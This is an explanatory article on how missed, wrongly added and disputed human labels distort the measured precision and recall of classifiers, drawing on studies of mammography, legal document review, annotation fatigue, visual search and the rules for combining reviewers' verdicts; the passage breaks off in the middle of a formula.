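# Missed labels in human-reviewed data and how they distort the measured accuracy of classifiers

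## Reference labels and what a classifier's score depends on

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes. It might sort mammograms into suspicious and clear ones, or transcripts of AI agents into those that contain a forbidden action and those that do not. Developers usually measure how well a classifier works by comparing its output with people's labels for the same items, which assumes that those labels are right. *Automated Analysis of Stereotypical Movements in Videos of Children With Autism* (Barami, Manelis-Baram and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that detects repetitive movements such as hand flapping. Initially, only 37% of what it flagged matched the human annotations. Two annotators then re-examined a sample of the clips, including supposed false alarms, and found many movements that the first annotators had missed. With the corrected labels, the figure for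 the same classifier on that sample was 67%.

### Flags, labels and the two-by-two table

Most classifiers give each item a score and flag the items that score at or above a chosen threshold. In the autism study, scores ran from 0 to 1 and the researchers set the threshold at 0.85, a value they call arbitrary. A lower threshold would have caught more movements but also raised more false alarms, so any figure for a classifier's performance applies only to the threshold at which it was measured.

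A positive is an item that truly has the property people are looking for, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Reference labels are the labels against which developers score the classifier. Many papers call them "ground truth" or a "gold standard". Medical researchers prefer "reference standard", which the US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. That method can still be wrong, which is why CLAIM, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, dropped "ground truth" in its 2024 edition, according to *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026).

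Suppose that reviewers watch 1,000 short clips and label 40 of them as showing a certain movement. A classifier flags 60 clips, and 30 of these are among the reviewers' 40. Everything that the usual scores need fits into a table with two rows and two columns:

| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

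Textbooks call the 30 clips at top left true positives, the 30 at top right false positives, the 10 at bottom left false negatives and the remaining 930 true negatives. These four counts determine the classifier's scores. The names assume that the reference labels are correct. Until somebody has checked the labels, the clips at top right, which the classifier flagged but which are labeled negative, are only apparent false positives.

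- Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive: true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 30/60 = 50%.
- Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of positives that the classifier flags: true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 30/40 = 75%.
- Specificity is the share of negatives that the classifier leaves alone: true negatives / (true negatives + false positives) = 930/960 = 97%.
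- Prevalence is the share of all items that are positive: 40/1,000 = 4%.

These are measured values, calculated from the reference labels. The true values would come from the facts about each clip, which may differ from the labels.

### Why rare things call for precision and recall

The most obvious score is accuracy, the share of all items on which flag and label agree. Here it is 960/1,000, or 96%. A program that never flagged anything would also reach 96%, because it would agree with the reviewers on all 960 negatives. Specificity, at 97%, is not much more informative, because the other 3% of the negatives are 30 wrongly flagged clips, as many as the classifier flagged correctly.

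Precision shows the problem at once. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give a small example with two sets of 20 items, one holding 10 positives and the other 5. Their classifier has a recall of 0.6, a specificity of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.6 on both. Its precision is 0.6 on the balanced set and 0.33 on the other. The general relation, with R for recall, S for specificity and p for prevalence, is

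precision = Rp / (Rp + (1 − S)(1 − p)).

The numerator is the share of all items that are positive and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are negative but flagged by mistake. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95% has a precision of 95% when half of the items are positive, but only 39% when 3.5% are. The annotated movements filled about 3.5% of the 580 hours of autism recordings. A fairly good classifier looking for something that rare could therefore have a precision of about 37% even against perfect labels, so a precision that low is not by itself evidence of faulty labels.

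Recall has to be reported alongside precision because a developer can raise either one by letting the other fall. A classifier that flagged only its highest-scoring clip might have 100% precision while finding only one of 40 positives.

### Four reasons for a disagreement

A flag and a label can disagree because the classifier was wrong, the reviewer missed something, the reviewers used a narrower definition than the developers, or the case is ambiguous. *Track Xplorer* (Cavallo and Demiralp, 2018) describes a project that ran into all four. Twenty-five people with Parkinson's disease wore motion sensors while they did set tasks. Technicians labelled their activities, and classifiers predicted the same activities from the sensor data. The team then replayed the video wherever the labels and predictions disagreed.

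Some of the flags were mistakes. A step detector in the patients' shoes counted foot tremor as steps, especially when a patient sat with crossed legs. A walking classifier that relied on a chest sensor flagged people getting up from a chair or buttoning a coat as walking.

Other flags were correct but the label was missing, sometimes because a technician had been distracted. In other stretches, the patient had walked out of the camera's view while the sensors kept recording, so the classifier had information that the annotator lacked. The team asked the annotator to mark these stretches and left them out of the score.

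The walking classifier also produced many apparent false positives in which nobody had made a mistake. The annotators used the label "walking" only when a patient took at least three steps in the same direction, while the developers had trained the classifier to detect any horizontal movement of the feet. Taking two steps to reach an object therefore counted as walking under the developers' definition but not the annotators'. Adding more annotators would not have fixed this, since all of them would have applied the three-step rule.

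The team had no settled definition of "turn." In meetings, they kept debating whether rotating the chest counts if the legs stay still, and how large the angle must be.

Some of a classifier's apparent mistakes are real and others come from faulty labels, and either kind can be more common, depending on the dataset. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large image classifier had made on part of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare classifiers. In 298 cases, their panel found the prediction correct or unclear, or the original label at fault. One photograph labelled "tape player" also showed a cassette, and another labelled "bee" showed a bee-fly, which is a fly. The other 378 were real mistakes, and the panel judged that about 40% of these would be obviously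 wrong to a person who knows the class definitions, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Counting all 676 as mistakes would have made the classifier look much worse than it was, but blaming them all on the labels would have been even less accurate, because more than half were real.

The two-by-two table cannot show which reason applies. In the example above, if the classifier was wrong about all 30 apparent false positives, its true precision is 50%. If the reviewers overlooked the movement in 20 of them, its true precision is 50/60, or 83%. Those 20 clips would be only 2% of all the clips but a third of the flagged ones, so a few labeling errors can greatly distort measured precision when positives are rare.

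The FDA guidance makes this point about medical tests. When a new test agrees poorly with the method it is compared against, the new test may be better or worse, and no statistical method can determine which. Collecting more cases does not help, because a larger sample reduces chance variation but not bias. Someone has to re-examine the items or bring in other evidence. The guidance therefore recommends that, when the comparison method does not qualify as a reference standard, manufacturers avoid the terms sensitivity and specificity and report the results of the same calculations as "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". Two methods can also agree and both be wrong, so some of the 930 clips that neither the classifier nor the reviewers picked out may still show the movement.

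### Missed labels, added labels and differences of judgement

A missed label is a positive that the reference labels record as negative. If the classifier finds it, the detection counts as a false positive. Reference labels can also record a negative as positive, and a classifier that correctly leaves such an item alone loses measured recall. The Parkinson's annotators also made this second error when they marked a few patients as walking before their feet had moved, probably because they knew from the protocol what was coming next.

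Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, studied a 2009 mock lawsuit exercise in which law students and contract attorneys decided whether documents were responsive, meaning covered by a request for evidence. Teams testing search methods could appeal any decision, and senior lawyers ruled on the appeals. They overturned 1,100 decisions that a document was not responsive and 1,552 decisions that it was, so wrongly added labels outnumbered missed ones among the successful appeals.

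Calling such decisions wrong presumes that there was a right answer, and some lawyers had argued that responsiveness is a matter of opinion. A disputed label may reflect an oversight, which the reviewer would correct on a second look at the same item under the same instructions, or a difference of judgement, in which two careful people have seen everything relevant and still disagree. Grossman and Cormack examined a sample of the overturned decisions, expecting to find mostly borderline documents. They judged the senior lawyer's answer to be the only reasonable one in nearly 90% of cases and the first reviewer's in about 5%. They considered about 5% arguable.

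That is strong evidence for oversight, with some reservations. The sample included only documents that a team had appealed successfully, which may favour clear mistakes, although the authors believe it favoured controversial documents. Grossman had also been the senior lawyer for one of the seven requests. When she judged ten of her own contested rulings again without seeing her earlier decisions, she reached the same decision in five.

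In their other experiment, eleven people, most of them well-known lawyers or judges, looked at 25 drawings of the letter T and, without using a ruler, picked out those that were taller than they were wide. They gave nine different sets of answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. This result is harder to dispute because the height and width of every T differed by more than 5%, so a ruler could settle each case. Disagreement between reviewers therefore doesn't prove that a question is subjective.

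In other tasks, much of the disagreement remains after annotators review their labels. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if the annotators who had chosen it no longer accepted any of their reasons for it. In one example, the text said that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the annotators judged the sentence that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had labelled this a contradiction and another had thought that it followed from the text. Both withdrew their labels, which left "neither", on the grounds that the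 text gives no upper limit.

The annotators upheld 1,712 of their 1,933 reasons. Even with the errors removed, the sentence pairs had an average of 1.5 different labels each. The researchers had deliberately chosen pairs that earlier annotators disagreed on, so ordinary data should contain less of this variation. Still, a scoring method that allows only one label per item would have marked some defensible answers wrong.

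### Where there is a fact to check against

A tumour is present or absent regardless of what a radiologist wrote about the scan, and later events can show which. Screening programmes learn a lot from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening and the next appointment. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed the earlier mammograms of 119 patients with such cancers. Radiologists could see signs of cancer in 37 cases but none in the other 82, even in hindsight. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a smaller review of 46 cases, radiologists classed 17% as missed and 41% as truly negative, with faint or non-specific signs in the rest.

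If an interval cancer was already present at the screening, "negative" was a missed label for the patient's disease, even if the image showed the radiologist no sign of it. If the cancer grew later, the label was correct at the time. A classifier may do better than the reader in some of these cases. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, researchers in Norway compared an AI program's scores with later diagnoses. The 1% of examinations with the highest scores included 8.1% of the interval cancers. Flags on the examinations of those patients would have counted as false alarms if judged against the radiologists' original verdicts.

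Even when a case has a true answer, the reference labels often aren't based on it. Alkhattab and Bokhary examined 44 studies of AI programs that detect apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In tests on human cadavers, a single digital X-ray view revealed 27% of the lesions confirmed by examining the tissue, while a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%. But in 33 of the 44 studies, the reference labels were an expert's reading of the same image the program received. A lesion that the image does not show is then missing from the labels and probably from the program's output, so the score does not drop. One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% against readings of the same X-rays and 47.9% against three-dimensional scans. The two evaluations also differed in size and patients, so the choice of reference explains an unknown part of the gap. Alkhattab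 and Bokhary add that an expert's reading is a fair reference if the developers claim only to find dark areas visible on an X-ray, not the disease itself.

Offensiveness has no definitive test comparable to a biopsy. Whether a post is offensive depends on how people take it, and a label records one person's judgement. Some researchers who work with language data keep the spread of judgements instead of forcing a single answer. A platform can also write a rule, for instance that any slur counts as offensive, and labels can then be right or wrong under that rule. With or without a rule, a moderator who skips the last paragraph of a post, where the slur is, has missed something. If there is no rule, a moderator who reads the whole post and takes no offence has made a different judgement.

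## Why reviewers miss positives, and how often

Most missed labels occur when a reviewer is shown a positive and does not mark it. Psychologists and radiologists have studied such misses for decades, mostly with images, and the best-documented cause is that positives are rare.

### Rarity

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to decide whether each display in a series contained a target. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

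Searchers who rarely find a target seem to give up on each display sooner and to want stronger evidence before they call something a target. Both habits make sense in ordinary life. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, point out that someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer is probably mistaken.

Fleck and Mitroff suggested a simpler explanation, that volunteers get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it by reflex. If this were the only cause, making people wait before they answer should solve the problem, but it doesn't. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists enforced waiting among several remedies that have failed. Another used an eye tracker to show searchers which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but they still missed as many rare targets.

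Evans and her co-authors tested whether the effect occurs among experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists under invented names. They added the cases slowly enough that the share of patients with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. One radiologist read each case, with a detection program's marks displayed on the images, and the group missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six, and each of the other eight by at least one.

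So at least someone could see the cancers. The experiment cannot completely isolate the effect of rarity, because the radiologists also knew in the second session that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% of the healthy cases, against 27% in the laboratory), as a stricter threshold would produce, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

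Searchers also seem to adjust to the rarity of each kind of target. In the game Airport Scanner, players look for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players get less practice with the rarest items, which may account for some of the gap. Still, the result suggests that a class with acceptable recall overall can contain subtypes that reviewers mostly overlook. Mitroff, one of the researchers, notes that about one mammogram in 100 shows cancer, but any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer.

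### Long sessions and long projects

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They also missed more of these jumps after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it is why rules require staff who screen cervical samples or airport baggage to take frequent breaks.

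Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found no such decline in data on 1.07 million women from England's screening programme. The 360 experts detected the same share of cancers throughout runs of up to 200 women without a 20-minute break, which took most of them over two hours. They sped up from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55, and sent fewer women for further tests, from 4.7% at the start of a run to 3.2% by the end. The researchers attributed that drop to fewer false alarms. Harder cases coming first is unlikely to explain the pattern, because in half of the trial the two experts who read each batch went through it in opposite orders, and both showed the same pattern.

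Unlike Mackworth's observers, these experts set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find a slight fall in cancers detected, about 5% over the first 100 cases in a run. Long sessions seem to reduce detection little, if at all, for experienced people who control their own pace.

Annotators may become less consistent when they label text for weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral or one of two rarer categories. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance), fell from 0.92 in the first of the seven main batches to 0.60 in the last. Two of the three students also gave the same label in longer and longer runs,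 which the researchers interpret as working on autopilot. How fast the students worked made no difference to agreement.

Timing was the strongest predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within the same minute, and 0.65 for tweets where the first and last label were more than a day apart. But the labelling of later batches was also more spread out, as coursework deadlines approached, so it is hard to tell whether the students were tired, distracted or slowly changing how they used the labels. Agreement also doesn't measure recall, because three tired annotators can agree perfectly by all choosing "neutral".

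*Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that participants in its laboratory study began to show signs of fatigue after about an hour. This rough figure is the only one for how long text annotators can work in a single sitting before tiring.

### Stopping after the first find

Radiologists noticed in the 1960s that a reader who had found one abnormality in an image was more likely to miss a second. They called this effect "satisfaction of search", on the theory that the reader feels the job is done and stops looking.

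Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested this theory by hiding faint faces in photographs of forests. Each scene had three versions, one with an easy face, one with a hard face and one with both, so the hard face was identical with or without the easy one. Sixty people recruited online found the hard face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% when the easy face was also there. For 18 radiologists, the figures were 68.5% and 50.0%. When online participants missed the hard face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing and 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy face. People who usually searched for longer after finding one face also had a smaller drop in how often they found the hard one.

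Early stopping probably isn't the only cause. In *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) review two rival theories. One is that finding one target primes people to look for similar ones. In simulated baggage searches, people did miss fewer second targets when these resembled the first. The other theory is that the first target takes up working memory. Searchers did better when the first target disappeared from the display as soon as they found it, which supports this idea. The review concludes that each theory explains only some of the results.

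Some reported effects have also turned out to be artefacts of the calculation. Researchers often count only the trials in which the searcher found the easy target first. This excludes trials in which the hard target happened to be conspicuous enough to be found first, so people look worse at finding second targets than they are. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) corrected for this in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, and the effect was no longer significant in two of their own data sets. Hollingworth and colleagues applied the same correction and still found an effect. Their participants found 46.2% of the hard faces after finding an easy one, compared with the 55.4% expected if there were no true effect.

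This matters for labelling when one item can contain several positives, such as an hour of video with many separate movements to mark, or when reviewers look for several properties at once. A reviewer who only needs to decide whether an item contains at least one example of a single property can safely stop at the first.

### Long or technical material

Reviewers never look at some positives, and look directly at others without recognising them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues used an eye tracker to tell these apart. Their volunteers searched for a T or an O in displays of 24 similar-looking characters and missed 32% of the targets. In a little over half of those misses, they never looked directly at the target, and in the rest they looked at it and moved on.

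Long material should mainly increase the first kind of miss, and technical material the second, since a reviewer has to know what a positive looks like. There is little direct evidence for either effect, and much of it concerns short texts. In the Setswana project, kappa was nearly the same for the shortest tweets (0.77) and the longest (0.73). But even a long tweet is only a few lines, so the result is weak evidence about 50-page contracts.

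A clear layout may help reviewers spot positives. Nama, Hennawy and colleagues (2021), in *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening*, studied how researchers screen titles and abstracts to find every study relevant to a medical question. They compared 28 eligible studies that rules for skipping a second reading would have lost with 55 that the rules would have kept. Only 36% of the lost studies had abstracts divided under headings, against 58% of the kept ones. With so few studies, this difference could be due to chance.

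### Criteria that leave cases open

Reviewers make fewer mistakes with criteria that need no interpretation. In Nama and colleagues' project, reviewers recorded why they rejected each abstract. In the first ten reviews the team analysed, nobody rejected an eligible study for being a conference abstract, a review article, a case report or animal research, or for covering the wrong age group. Wrong rejections tended to be for reasons that require judgement, such as the wrong diagnosis, exposure or outcome. Rejections with two or more recorded reasons were also wrong much less often than those with one.

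*How did I miss that?* found a similar effect with pictures. Observers searched simultaneously for specific objects and for anything that belonged to a broad category. When category targets made up 20% of all targets, observers missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific ones. When both kinds were equally common, observers missed 23% and 9%, and the gap closed when category targets were four times as common as specific ones. Reviewers therefore seem most likely to miss positives when a class is both loosely defined and rare, as are many of the behaviours that people build classifiers to find.

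When criteria are open to interpretation, some apparent misses are differences of judgement. The Setswana annotators disagreed over whether a tweet was "negative" or "neutral" 1,448 times, far more often than over any other two labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues argue that many of these tweets are ambiguous, because political comment in Setswana is often indirect or ironic. Annotators would still have disagreed about those tweets if they had been better rested. But the same disagreement became more common in later batches, which suggests that carelessness also played some part.

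### The surrounding items

A reviewer's verdict on a document can also depend on which other documents they have been reading. In *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack (2016) had people judge the same documents as part of different review sets. In some sets, the other documents were chosen at random or because a classifier was unsure about them. In others, they were the documents the classifier ranked as most likely to be relevant. People judged the shared documents relevant 54% of the time in the first kind of set and 42% in the second, a difference far too large to be chance. The shared documents included both relevant and irrelevant ones, and the result held under several definitions of relevance.

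In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited* (Smucker and Jethani, 2010), people were more likely to judge a document relevant when it appeared in search results with low precision than in results with high precision.

This looks like the reverse of the low-prevalence effect, in which people become more willing to say "yes" when positives are common. One possible explanation is that relevance comes in degrees. A half-relevant document looks better among irrelevant documents than among excellent ones, whereas a T is a T regardless of the letters around it. If so, rarity would mainly make people miss things that are hard to spot, and context would mainly affect borderline cases.

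Reviewers may label fewer of a classifier's top-ranked documents positive when they see only those documents than when the same documents are mixed into a random batch. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) therefore treats a reviewer's verdict as indirect evidence of relevance.

### How researchers measure a reviewer's recall

Calculating a reviewer's recall requires information about the positives the reviewer missed. Researchers can plant known positives, have other people label all the same items, or wait for later events to show which items were positive. They can also estimate the total number of positives from the overlap between two independent searches.

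Evans and her co-authors planted known positives among mammograms. Airport authorities routinely do the same with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. Undercover testers have also carried mock weapons through checkpoints. In one operation, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite, screeners missed over 70% of the knives, guns and explosives.

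The method also works for text. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, asked three annotators to confirm that 72 arguments written by a language model to be sound really were. To check that the annotators were paying attention, they planted eight arguments that an existing dataset labels as fallacies. The annotators caught seven, seven and six of them. This suggests they were paying attention, but it gives only a very rough estimate of recall, because seven out of eight is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. The annotators were also given the name of each argument's reasoning pattern and the question that a sound argument of that kind must answer, which someone looking for fallacies in ordinary text would not have.

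Planting gives the right answer only if several things are true.

- The planted items must really be positive. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers in the mammogram study, while the fallacies relied on the labels of another dataset.
- They must be as hard to find as natural ones. This is difficult to guarantee, because a planted positive is by definition one that somebody has already found. Evans and her co-authors partly dealt with this by including mammograms that a radiologist had originally passed as clear and that showed the cancer only in hindsight. Positives that nobody has ever noticed cannot be in the sample.
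- Reviewers must not recognise them as plants. None of the radiologists in the clinic reported noticing that a case was out of place.
- The planting must not change how people search.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues show that the last assumption can easily fail. In their eye-tracking experiment, they added 50 displays with known targets to a run of 150 ordinary ones and told volunteers after each added display where the target was. Detection of targets in the ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another experiment, volunteers who saw only one of the two targets in the added displays got better at finding only that one. A further test suggested that volunteers improved because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback. Frequent planting can therefore make reviewers look better than they are when nobody is testing them. Rare planting avoids this but is slow, which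 is why it took nine months to place 100 mammograms.

The alternative is to have more than one person label everything. In the first ten reviews that Nama and colleagues analysed, two reviewers independently judged each of 8,986 abstracts. A third person or the lead researcher settled disagreements. The final lists held 325 eligible studies, and 56 of these (17.2%) had been rejected by one of their two reviewers. If only one of the two, picked at random, had read each abstract, 28 of those 56 would have been lost on average. A single reviewer therefore misses 28/325 = 8.6% of eligible studies and has a recall of about 91%.

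This calculation assumes that the final list is complete. If both reviewers rejected an eligible study, it never reached the list and counts as a correct rejection, so the true recall is probably somewhat lower than 91%. Reviewers who miss the same studies can appear to have excellent recall by this method. Relabelling with better-qualified reviewers or more time reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

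Where later events reveal missed positives, reviewers' misses can be estimated without relying on more human readers. In the English screening data, doctors found 8,761 cancers through screening and another 2,046 from symptoms within three years, which gives the programme a recall of 81%. This figure probably understates the share of visible cancers that readers caught, because many interval cancers cannot be seen at the screening.

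The measured figures vary a great deal between fields:

| Task | Reviewers | Known positives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms in the clinic (Evans and colleagues) | 14 radiologists, one per case | 50 planted cancers | 70% |
| The same mammograms in a laboratory | 6 radiologists, each reading all cases | The same 50 cancers | 88% |
| English breast screening (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues) | Two experts per woman | 10,807 cancers found at screening or within three years | 81% |
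| Abstracts for medical reviews (Nama and colleagues) | One reviewer per abstract | 325 studies on the final lists | 91% |
| Fallacies in short arguments (Singh and colleagues) | Three annotators | 8 planted fallacies | 88%, 88% and 75% |
| Airport baggage (operation cited by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues) | Security screeners | Mock weapons carried by undercover testers | Under 30% |

The figures in the table can't be used to rank the professions, because the targets differ in difficulty and the undercover testers were presumably trying to get past the screeners. The fairest comparison is between the two rows for the same 50 cancers, where recall still differed by 18 percentage points between the clinic and the laboratory. Recall measured in a test session with many positives may therefore be higher than the same reviewers' recall in everyday work.

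## Second reviewers and adjudication

A second reviewer may notice a positive that the first overlooked, so many projects have two or more people label the same items. How much this helps depends on how the project combines their labels and how often the reviewers miss the same positives.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Four rules are common:

- Accept a positive if any reviewer reports it. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, describe a Dutch breast screening region where a woman had further tests if either of two radiologists wanted them.
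- Take the majority. For part of *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, three workers labelled each item and the label with two or more votes won.
- Send disagreements to another judge, usually a more senior one. Breast Screen Victoria in Australia calls in a third radiologist when the first two disagree, according to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.
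- Have the reviewers discuss the item until they agree. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, the two raters compared their reasons and settled on a joint score whenever they had differed by two points or more.

Projects often mix these rules. For instance, the SafeTutors team sent a senior researcher the 4.2% of items on which all three workers disagreed.

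Suppose that each reviewer finds 70% of positives and that their misses are independent. Two reviewers both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of positives, so counting an item as positive if either reviewer flags it gives a recall of 91%. Under the same rule, three reviewers all miss 0.3³ = 2.7%, and recall is 97.3%. Requiring a majority of the three lowers recall to 78.4%, because all three find 0.7³ = 34.3% of positives and exactly two find 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%.

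Calling in the third reviewer only when the first two disagree also gives 78.4%, with less work. The first two reviewers both find the same 49% of positives, only one finds another 42%, and the third reviewer recognises 70% of that 42%. A more accurate third reviewer raises the total, but never above 91%, because the third reviewer doesn't see the 9% that both missed. If the first two discuss their disagreements instead, the total can be anywhere from 49%, if they always settle on negative, to 91%, if they always settle on positive.

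Reviewers also mark negatives as positive. Suppose that each does so for 2% of negatives, again independently, in a set of 1,000 items with 40 positives:

| Rule | Positives found (of 40) | Negatives wrongly marked (of 960) | Share of positive labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 28 | 19 | 59% |
| Both of two | 20 | Under 1 | 98% |
| Either of two | 36 | 38 | 49% |
| Any of three | 39 | 56 | 41% |
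| Majority of three | 31 | 1 | 97% |

Accepting any reviewer's report means including all the reviewers' mistakes as well as their correct finds. Against the any-of-three labels, a perfect classifier would have a measured recall of only 41%, because it would correctly not flag the 56 wrongly marked items.

The Dutch figures show the same trade-off. Among 99,013 mammograms, the first radiologist picked out 2,928, of which 616 showed cancer. The second radiologist added 612, of which 82 showed cancer and 530 were false alarms. In a screening programme, further tests separate the cancers from the false alarms. A team that builds a dataset without such tests would keep all 530 false alarms as positives.

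### What adjudicators discard

Adjudication removes many wrongly added labels, but also some correct ones. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured both effects on the mammograms of 45,602 women in London. They compared reading by two humans with reading by one human and a Google AI program. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the disagreements and, at one of the two centres, the cases that both readers had wanted to call back.

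| | Recall before arbitration | Recall after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| Human reader and AI | 65.4% | 49.2% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

"Before arbitration" means that a flag from either reader counted. Recall is low throughout because the researchers included cancers that doctors found only later, during 39 months of follow-up, and some of these may not have been visible at the screening.

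Arbitration erased most of the AI program's advantage in recall. The arbitrators overruled 93 of its correct flags, 80 of which were for cancers discovered later. They often had a reason to overrule the program, because in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, it had marked the wrong place, and an arbitrator who looked there would have found nothing.

A negative verdict from adjudicators may also be less reliable than one on which both reviewers agreed. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites two studies in which interval cancers were more common after a consensus meeting had dismissed a suspicious reading than after both readers had cleared the woman.

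The choice of rule can greatly change a classifier's score. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students and AI researchers looked for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions, and the language model GPT-5 checked the same answers. The annotators unanimously found an error in only six of the 1,741 short sections that contained a claim. The model's precision was 2% on the sections where the annotators all agreed. Medical experts and fact checkers then ruled on 834 sections, nearly all of which had divided the annotators or had been labeled differently by the annotators and the model. Adding either group's rulings to the labels raised the precision of the same output to 90%. Measured against these expanded labels, a single annotator had a recall of about 20%.

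Some of that change reflects a wider definition of error, since the adjudicators sometimes counted missing information and bad citations, which the first annotators' instructions did not ask for. The model's flags also influenced which sections the adjudicators saw. When Cecil and Freedman scored new runs of the model, whose flags nobody had adjudicated, precision and recall both fell, though recall was still far above a single annotator's.

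Projects also differ in what they show the adjudicator. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of AI answers about cancer patients, the adjudicator saw both annotators' answers, evidence and comments side by side. This helps when one annotator found a detail the other overlooked. Cecil and Freedman also let adjudicators read earlier comments before giving a final verdict, but they warn that a persuasive comment can be wrong.

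### Positives that everyone misses

The 91% and 97.3% figures hold only if reviewers' misses are independent. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, tested independence by showing volunteers the same displays of letters twice. If misses are random, the share of targets that a person misses both times should equal the first miss rate multiplied by the second. It did, almost exactly, for clear white letters on grey. When the letters varied in contrast against a mottled background, people missed the faint ones both times more often than chance would predict.

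Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, 2024) repeated the test with letters that were easy to see but hard to tell apart. They estimated that 20% of misses were tied to the particular target when it stood apart from other letters, and 30% when it was in a cluster. The rest were random, which suggests that a second reader could catch many of them.

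But these volunteers were checking their own work, and half of the displays contained a target. Chen and Howe cite an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group in which targets were rare and a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. When targets are rare, all searchers may require stronger evidence before reporting one, and so miss the same faint targets.

Radiologists' misses overlap too. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* reports on a trial in Oslo that found 230 cancers using ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis, which produces a layered X-ray image. One reading of the ordinary mammograms found 146 of the cancers and another found 152. If their misses had been independent, the two readings would have had about 28 missed cancers in common. They had 55 in common, so together they found 76% of the cancers instead of the expected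 88%.

Li and colleagues also give a formula for the share of targets, d, that are out of a searcher's reach:

d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂),

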